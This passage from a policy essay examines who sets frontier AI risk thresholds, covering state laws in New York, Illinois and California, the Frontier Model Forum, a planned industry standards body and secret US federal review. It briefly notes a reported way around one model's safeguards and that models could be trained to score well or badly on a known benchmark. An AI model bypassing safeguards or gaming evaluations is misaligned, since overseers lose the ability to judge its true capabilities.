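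New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The requirement that large developers pay the office's costs may be more useful, because it gives the office a source of money for staff.

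Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois added a duty to hire an independent auditor every year, and DLA Piper (2026) reported that no other AI law in the United States had this requirement.

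The table compares the three laws. The Illinois column relies partly on the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the text as one chamber passed it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the harm? | Legislature: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | Legislature, same definition | Legislature, same definition |
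| Who sets the tolerated risk? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who sets the capability threshold? | Developer, which describes its approach | Developer, which describes it "in detail" | Developer, which describes its approach |
| Who chooses the test? | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who decides whether a model has crossed? | Developer | Developer | Developer; an auditor checks compliance each year from 2028 |
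| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

A shared definition of harm saves companies from managing three different lists, but it also means that one state's choice has spread to two others. The findings in SB 53 give no reason for picking 50 people rather than 20 or 500, although this is one of the few value judgments about AI risk that an American legislature has expressed as a number.

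Under the Illinois bill, the auditor examines whether a developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, which among other things requires the developer to implement and follow its own framework. The auditor describes any material deviations, assesses the developer's internal controls and can see unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to Cooley (2026).

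In a dispute like the one between Anthropic and METR over whether AI progress had doubled in speed, an Illinois auditor could examine the private evidence and report that Anthropic had misapplied its threshold. The Attorney General could then use that finding in a case against the company. But the law would give the auditor no basis for objecting that a doubling was too high a threshold.

Developers release new models every few months, so an annual audit may also find a mistake long after the public has started using the model. It would still make the next mistake less likely, particularly if the report showed that the company's procedures were at fault. Unlike the compulsory outside review in Anthropic's policy, the Illinois audit doesn't depend on what the company has concluded about its own model.

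### What private verifiers and auditors may decide in California

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that could partly fill the gap in verification. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone further. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, it included a state commission on AI standards and safety that would have published minimum and advanced safety standards. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the commission. Instead, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for recognising verifiers by 1 January 2028, and each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use.

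A verifier may therefore choose the test, and perhaps also decide what result is worrying. The agency decides whether the verifier is qualified, and can later suspend or remove it for conflicts of interest or for failing to follow appropriate standards. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It consults consumer, labour and civil society groups, among others, "as appropriate".

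SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A developer that wants an assessment chooses a verifier and pays it market rates. Suppose one verifier flags a model when it doubles a novice's chance of success, and another only when it raises that chance tenfold. A developer would have an obvious reason to hire the second, unless the agency refused to recognise such a lax method.

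The law may still influence developers through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. A company might hire a verifier to help show that it was careful. Over time, judges and juries could come to treat the verifiers' methods as a sign of reasonable care, which would give private bodies some influence over how much risk is tolerated, even though no legislature granted them that influence.

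From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit a company if a financial or business relationship would be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final digest mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apparently join the company as soon as the audit ends.

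Illinois's compulsory audits begin in January 2028, the same month California's criteria for verifiers are due, so Illinois may provide the customers that California's system lacks. Under the Illinois bill, auditors are to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but frontier AI has few of these so far. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers is feasible, according to DLA Piper. If auditors in several states adopt the same methods, whoever writes them will have more say over how companies test their models than SB 53 gives any public official.

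## Can an industry body set common thresholds?

Illinois will require auditors from 2028, and they will need shared standards. The Frontier Model Forum, a body that frontier developers already have, could write them. Its members agree on which dangers need thresholds and roughly what those thresholds should describe. They have not agreed how high to set them, and in September 2026 three members were planning a new organisation to go further.

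### Who belongs to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the same six members. A company that wants to join must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum defines a frontier model fairly broadly, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Even so, xAI, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

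Members' fees pay for the Forum. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, or $500,000 per member on average. That is enough to bring experts together and publish papers, but probably not to test every member's models. The board has one employee from each member company, and most of them work on policy or public affairs.

Nobody from outside the companies sits on the board. In the Forum's founding statement, *Our purpose*, the companies promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". In September 2024 the Forum's *Our mission* page still promised one, with leaders from academia and civil society. Two years later, *Our mission* no longer mentioned the advisory board.

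### What the members have agreed

The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) distinguishes two thresholds that companies apply in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" is the level of ability at which a model, without further safeguards, could enable extreme harm. When a model crosses it, the company examines the danger more closely and may strengthen its protections. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" then determines whether the company can safely continue with those protections in place. If it can't, the company should pause or restrict the model.

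If all the companies used the same enabling threshold, they would start to worry at the same point but could still disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose two companies each have a model that helps novices make a pathogen, and both add filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests. One company may think this is enough to release its model, while the other, which tolerates less risk, does not.

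The Forum reported an emerging consensus on the same three domains that participants at the Paris meeting had noticed: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous models. Every member's framework covers at least two of them. Harmful manipulation is on the EU Code's compulsory list but is not part of the consensus. The Forum also puts large-scale economic harm at "tens of billions of dollars", at least ten times the figure in California's law.

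Members come closest to a common threshold in biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, which the Forum published in May 2025, found slight variations on the same idea in all six frameworks: a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The table shows how the companies' wordings differed at the time.

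| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Existing tools, including other frontier models |
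| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor, at its highest level | Tools and information now available |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools of 2021 |

The choice of baseline alone could make two companies disagree about the same model. Suppose a novice's chance of making a weapon was 1 in 1,000 with the tools of 2021, is 2 in 1,000 with today's tools, and would be 3 in 1,000 with a new model. OpenAI, which compares the model with the tools of 2021, would conclude that it triples the chance. Amazon, which compares it with today's tools, would conclude that it raises the chance by half. The Forum calls the right baseline an open question. It fears that a fixed year would hold back careful developers if others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

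All six wordings also depend on a term such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which the Forum did not define. It suggested that consensus on the meaning of "significant" might be useful, and repeated the suggestion nine months later in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). That paper identified two common cyber thresholds, one for helping non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks and one for carrying out whole attacks without human intervention. But Meta's threshold involves breaking into a well-protected corporate network, while Google DeepMind's refers only to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The Forum also conceded that developers give models different tools and prompts during tests, which makes their results hard to compare.

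None of these papers sets a common level, and the Forum's *Publications* page listed no later paper on thresholds as of September 2026. The February 2026 paper proposes a shared procedure. Companies would use training compute to select models, then compare each with a reference model to see whether its abilities had materially changed. They would still have to agree on how large a change counts as material.

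So far, individual firms have given the Forum very little control over their thresholds. The Forum consulted experts from universities and governments, and its papers give companies a common vocabulary. But the "consensus" on biology largely describes what six companies had already written, and no member has to change its threshold to match. The Forum also doesn't claim the right to decide how much risk is tolerable. It wrote in June 2025 that this requires "inclusive public discourse" and "appropriate governance structures to represent collective values".

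### What a common threshold could achieve

With a common test and pass mark, outsiders could see which company was running the greatest risk. Some of the groundwork exists. The AI Safety Fund, funded by the Forum's founders and several philanthropies, supported the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. Companies, regulators and academics can all use it. In March 2025 the members also agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities, so a company that discovers one can warn the others before their models acquire it.

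A common threshold could also reduce the pressure to undercut careful rivals, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its pause pledge. Suppose a company would lose $3 billion by delaying a model alone, but only $500 million if its competitors also waited. If it values the extra safety at $1 billion, it will wait only if its competitors do. But each company could then win its rivals' customers by breaking the agreement, so there would need to be inspections and some penalty for cheating. The Forum's threshold papers provide for neither.

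The Forum could not impose a threshold on DeepSeek or xAI, which are not members. If members adopted a strict threshold, customers might move to companies outside the group. A voluntary body also has trouble imposing a strict threshold on its own members, because the least careful company can refuse it or leave.

Agreement on thresholds can also spread mistakes. The Forum's cyber paper notes that most frameworks set thresholds for help to low-skilled attackers and generally do not discuss highly skilled, well-resourced ones, although these could do the most harm. One company may notice a gap like this if each writes its thresholds independently, but they will probably all miss it if they copy a common text. People outside the industry might catch it, so there is a practical reason as well as a democratic one to include them in setting thresholds.

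### Why peer pressure worked in the nuclear industry

The usual precedent for successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an inspection body that American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident. The best-known study of it, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' shared fear that one bad operator could hurt them all.

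The institute sends teams, including engineers from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. It does not publish the grades, but it has announced them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to sit among peers who knew it was badly run. The criticism was hard to dismiss because it came from people who ran reactors themselves.

Embarrassment was not always enough without action by the regulator. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then sent the company's board a severe assessment of its management, and pressure from peers helped to force out its top executives soon afterwards.

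The companies' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, added financial pressure by making membership of the institute a condition of cover and taking the grades into account when setting premiums. The companies also had less to lose by cooperating than AI developers do. In the 1980s most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so they did not risk losing customers to another utility by letting its engineers visit.

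The Commission, not the institute, set the level of tolerated risk. It licensed the reactors and in 1986 published safety goals, under which a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The institute encouraged companies to do better than the law required, but it gave the public no say. A campaign group sued for reports that the institute had shared with the Commission, and a federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992.

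AI developers have some of the same fear of a shared disaster, since officials questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face. But they compete for the same customers, and no American agency licenses their models on safety grounds. The EU's AI Office, which can order a model off the market, is the closest equivalent to the regulator that backed the nuclear inspectors. The precedent therefore supports an industry body that works alongside a regulator much more than one that replaces it.

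### Amodei's plan and competition law

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Three months earlier, Anthropic had proposed that leading developers find a coordinated way to pause, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). As the law firm Fladgate summarises it in *AI Round-Up* (2026), the essay proposes that outside evaluators have permanent access to companies to check their safety measures, that frontier developers coordinate on common safety standards, and that democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate with one another.

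Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, but it could not adopt common standards without other companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's call, and Musk suggested that companies test one another's models before release. This resembles the nuclear inspections, except that the inspectors would examine a direct competitor's unreleased product.

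Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected industry-wide coordination. Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta is one of the Forum's six members, so the Forum would struggle to adopt a binding common threshold even if the other five wanted one.

Amodei also asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves ("per se") and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A shared test resembles a technical standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason. But if all the leading companies promised to withhold any model that crossed a threshold, they would be limiting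 supply together, as a cartel does. An article in the legal publication Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

Uncertainty about antitrust law may discourage even harmless cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working together would attract regulators' scrutiny. Another Lawfare article proposes that the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such a statement would cover shared tests more clearly than a coordinated halt.

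The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned of "moat digging". He has a point, because Google can pay for expensive tests much more easily than a start-up can. A waiver that covered only tests and halts, and let officials see what the companies had agreed, would carry less of this danger than a general permission to cooperate.

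### The planned Standards Authority

The companies had begun to discuss a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight.

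According to 李's Chinese account of the same plan, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would work out how to put the companies' existing safety promises into practice, support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also write the criteria for which models need evaluation. These tasks would give it far more influence over tests than the Forum has, and some influence over capability levels. The reported plans do not include a common limit on how much risk to tolerate.

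Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, although the authority's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Three companies would then decide when a competitor's model was dangerous enough to need scrutiny. Some people in the industry worry that this would create a barrier to entry. People discussed for senior posts included outsiders such as Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science director, and Beth Barnes of METR, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Such outsiders would bring independence and expertise but would not represent the public.

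*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency approves most of its rules. The standards body Hassabis proposed in July, with US government backing, would be closer to FINRA than the version the companies are now planning. Without government backing, a company that disliked a threshold could leave the authority and keep selling its models.

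In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", promising to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. Google, one of the three companies behind the planned authority, has not signed.

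## What happens when a government sets the threshold itself?

The planned Standards Authority would have no government backing. In June 2026 the US government began setting its own threshold, for models that are good at hacking. A government can bind companies that disagree with it, and it answers to voters in its own country. However, the Trump administration has kept its criteria secret, and it intervened in the release of two companies' models before it had finished writing those criteria.

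### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from foreign communications, makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

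The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models have crossed it. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* interprets it as giving the director the final decision on each model, which would mean that one official both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. Trump also gave no figure for how much risk to tolerate, so the director has to choose one, at least implicitly.

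The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

A developer with a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. News reports often misdescribe this as 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. A draft from May allowed the government 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

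A developer that disagrees with a designation cannot appeal under the order, which, as is standard for executive orders, creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. On paper, a developer hardly needs an appeal, because taking part is voluntary and the order does not authorise any mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned instead that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed away, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

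### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model, on Tuesday 9 June and that it was offline by Friday 12 June. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a Department of Commerce letter placing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, according to *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026).

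The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to the models. Anthropic said that it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm's analysis, gives these details. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told White House officials that his staff had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Such a method could give users access to the model's full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

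On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It gave no exemption for Fable 5. Mondaq says the second letter came one week after the first, but the dates it gives are two weeks apart. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counts nineteen days for the whole shutdown, which would put its end at about 1 July.

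Commerce relied on two existing powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq calls it novel to treat access to an AI model as an export.

Ten days before the first letter, Trump had signed an order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The order left the agencies' other powers alone, so strictly speaking there was no contradiction. But Anthropic still needed a licence, so the disclaimer protected developers much less than it seemed to.

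Export controls were also a poor fit for the danger. If foreign criminals could get around the safeguards, American criminals could too. On its face, the letter would have let an extortionist in Ohio keep using Fable 5 while barring a French engineer at Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Officials did not publish a capability level that the models had crossed or a standard that their safeguards had failed. Amazon invests in Anthropic and also develops its own models, so outsiders had good reason to ask whether its complaint met any standard, but they had no way to find out.

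### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had previewed their capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on the framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases". According to De Mooy, the restricted stage lasted two weeks, which means until about 10 July.

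OpenAI agreed to a request, and no official is known to have ordered it to, but it made the decision two weeks after its main competitor lost two models overnight. De Mooy thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. She says that about 100 organisations had early access in August and that the government had not published criteria for choosing them. These choices matter because a bank on the list can repair its software before attackers get the model, while a smaller competitor has to wait.

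Both episodes were informal decisions about particular models, made while the agencies were still writing the new threshold. It is hard to tell whether the government would have treated another company the same way.

### What became of the framework

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies, unlike the public, therefore had a chance to comment on the rules for reviewing their own models.

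On 10 September the framework was still confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies had to release a review's results or even disclose that it had taken place. The public knows about OpenAI's submission of Astra only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the campaign group Protect Democracy. There was no sign of a published framework by early December.

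The public has also lost a source of information. The Department of Commerce has a small centre that tests frontier models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Superintelligence. De Mooy writes that a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, and members of Congress began asking why in August. In November, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press article, cited two former officials as saying that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it more money.

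A government's right to judge a model is much less useful if it cannot hire people who are able to do so. The centre could use more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months.

### Do the companies' agreements with the White House name a threshold?

The leading developers have not opposed federal review in principle. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already backed outside testing of models before release, and OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the Commerce centre more money and support. A national review could spare developers from having to satisfy several states separately, and the events of June also gave them reason to want one with predictable rules.

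Instead, they got a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*), though some reports treat that as a separate agreement.

The two-page accord contains no capability threshold. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promises four layers of control:

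- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports.

The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. Like auditors in Illinois, the auditor therefore has no basis for objecting to a lax threshold. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

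When officials met the signatories again on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones concern oversight arrangements and again do not include a level of capability or risk.

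The table compares the three federal interventions.

| | Executive order and framework | Commerce letters to Anthropic | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger covered | Cyberattacks | Reportedly, hacking by people who bypass safeguards | Areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats |
| Who sets the capability threshold? | NSA director | Commerce, if it used one | Each company |
| Is the threshold public? | No | No | The accord contains none |
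| Can a company refuse to take part? | Yes, in principle | No | Yes |

The measure that a company had to comply with had no stated threshold. The accord covers the widest range of dangers but lets the companies decide when a danger is serious enough to act on.

### Three objections

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government may reasonably review frontier models before release, but objects that the review depends on officials' discretion instead of rules. Under the test she proposes, a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access and why, how to challenge a decision, and what the public will learn.

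She would require each review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as release, release with conditions, or restriction under a named law, with written reasons. If the government's time ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked another legal power. This default would prevent a review from becoming an indefinite ban, but it could also reward a company for answering questions slowly until the deadline passed. The rule would work better if the clock stopped while the government waited for information from the developer.

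The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried about abuse of power. It notes that the government has "no threshold it must clear" before it takes a model off the market. Officials need not publish their reasons, and a president could punish a company for making a chatbot he considered "too woke" while claiming that the model was dangerous. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior defence official on Trump's AI task force, vowed in October to use export controls and other powers against companies that do not cooperate with the government. His vow gives Cato's fear some support, and cooperation is a much vaguer standard than any company's capability threshold.

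The institute slightly overstates its case when it argues that a company cannot appeal or go to court. Export regulations generally allow an appeal to a senior official in the same department, and a company could still bring a constitutional claim. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, and a company that was given no written reasons would find it hard to prove that the decision was politically motivated.

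Dean Ball made a broader argument in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026, before the order existed. He had helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, and he joined OpenAI in June. Ball rejected a licensing agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. He doubted that one body could understand every risk from a general-purpose technology, and he expected both the industry and its opponents to put political pressure on it. Licensing, he wrote, would be "too deep a concentration of power". He preferred transparency laws, specialised government testing for national security risks, and a network of private organisations that check developers' safety claims.

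Ball's argument about scope is weaker against the order, because the NSA has to judge only hacking, a subject in which it is expert. His argument about concentrated power is stronger, because a single official makes the final decision. But private verifiers would not fully solve the problem he describes, because someone would still have to decide how much risk to tolerate, and if the government doesn't, the company probably will.

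### Does security require secrecy?

The case for classifying the benchmark is fairly strong. A good test of hacking ability may contain unpatched vulnerabilities, and publishing it would reveal them to attackers. Companies could also train their models to do well or badly on the test if they knew the questions. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, welcomed classified benchmarks as a step toward managing security risks more systematically. Reed, the *Semafor* columnist who criticised the secrecy, conceded that a government would want to keep knowledge about offensive cyber capabilities private anyway.

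A government may also know things about attackers that no company does. Suppose people will tolerate one additional successful attack on hospitals a year. A company believes ten groups each try once a year with a 5% chance of success, so a model could raise each group's chance to 15% without exceeding that limit (10 × 0.10 = 1). But the NSA has intercepted messages showing that there are actually 40 groups. The model could then raise each group's chance only to 7.5% (40 × 0.025 = 1), so the capability threshold should be much lower. This is a good reason to have the NSA help write the threat model, though it would be foolish to make the agency publish the messages.

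A government can do all of this with a public threshold. De Mooy points to export controls, for which the government has published limits on encryption strength and computer performance for decades while keeping its assessment methods classified. Current American rules, for example, single out encryption with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits, so a manufacturer can tell whether its product exceeds the limit. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* similarly accepts secrecy for details that would help an attacker, but not for the definition of a covered model.

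The comparison is imperfect because an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key, while a developer often learns what a model can do only after training and testing it. Even with a published threshold, a company could not always predict whether its model would cross it, but it could plan better than it can now. OpenAI publishes its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which describes the attacks a model must be able to carry out. The description gives attackers no instructions, and the NSA could publish a similar one while keeping the test questions secret.

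One serious argument remains for some secrecy about the exact level. If the NSA published both the tolerated risk and the permitted increase in the hospital example, a reader could divide one by the other and learn that the agency knew of 40 groups. Officials could prevent this by publishing a range or a rounded figure.

The NSA also has its own interest in these models. It breaks into foreign systems to gather intelligence, so a model that is dangerous in other hands may be very useful to it. The Congressional Research Service reports that three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling security agencies to arrange with developers for agency staff to have wide access to the best models. The government is therefore both an examiner of these models and an eager customer for them. An agency in this position might be too quick to declare models covered, because it would then see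 them first, or it might be too lenient with a supplier. Outsiders cannot tell whether either has happened while the criteria and results are secret.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could require the government to publish its threshold, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in July, combines transparency rules, independent audits and security testing. According to De Mooy, it sets its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, so a developer could know before training whether the law applied. That would make coverage more predictable than under the order, but it would not settle which capabilities would require a developer to withhold a model.

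Other proposals address parts of the problem. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Department of Commerce to tell congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment. The FRONTIER Act would have outside experts evaluate companies' safety frameworks.

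The Democrats swept the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, so such bills may get a more serious hearing in the new Congress. Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) expected many of the proposals to struggle to become law. He didn't think companies should write their own rules, but he asked who would set the criteria for judging a model safe and doubted that government agencies could hire enough people who understand these systems.

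### Authority without an open procedure

The NSA director has a better answer than any company to Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?" Americans elect the president, who nominates the director, and the Senate votes on the nomination. Congress can hold hearings, cut the agency's budget or change the law. The public has no similar link to the chief executive of Anthropic or OpenAI. But its control over the director is fairly indirect, and the foreign users whom Commerce shut out in June have no such control.

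The federal procedure is worse than the companies' own because outsiders can't check the threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish theirs, and outsiders have found vague words, missing numbers and changes that suited the companies. If the NSA loosened the federal threshold for a favoured company, outsiders would have no changelog or earlier version with which to detect the change.

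Secrecy also weakens the government's democratic authority. Voters can approve or punish a decision only if they know roughly what it was. When Americans voted in November, they could not tell whether their government's threshold was stricter than OpenAI's or so lax that no existing model would cross it.

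## What can expert panels contribute?

Developers sell AI models and the NSA wants to use them for espionage, but a panel of outside experts could check a secret threshold without either conflict of interest. Experts can also estimate things that no test measures directly, such as how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success. However, they have much less claim to decide how much risk other people should bear, and fairly few experts specialise in thresholds.

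### The 2024 survey

Schuett and colleagues ran the first survey on thresholds for advanced AI from mid-September to mid-October 2024 and published it in August 2025. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 experts, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average scores for the five statements about who should set thresholds.

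| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder panels | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | -0.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
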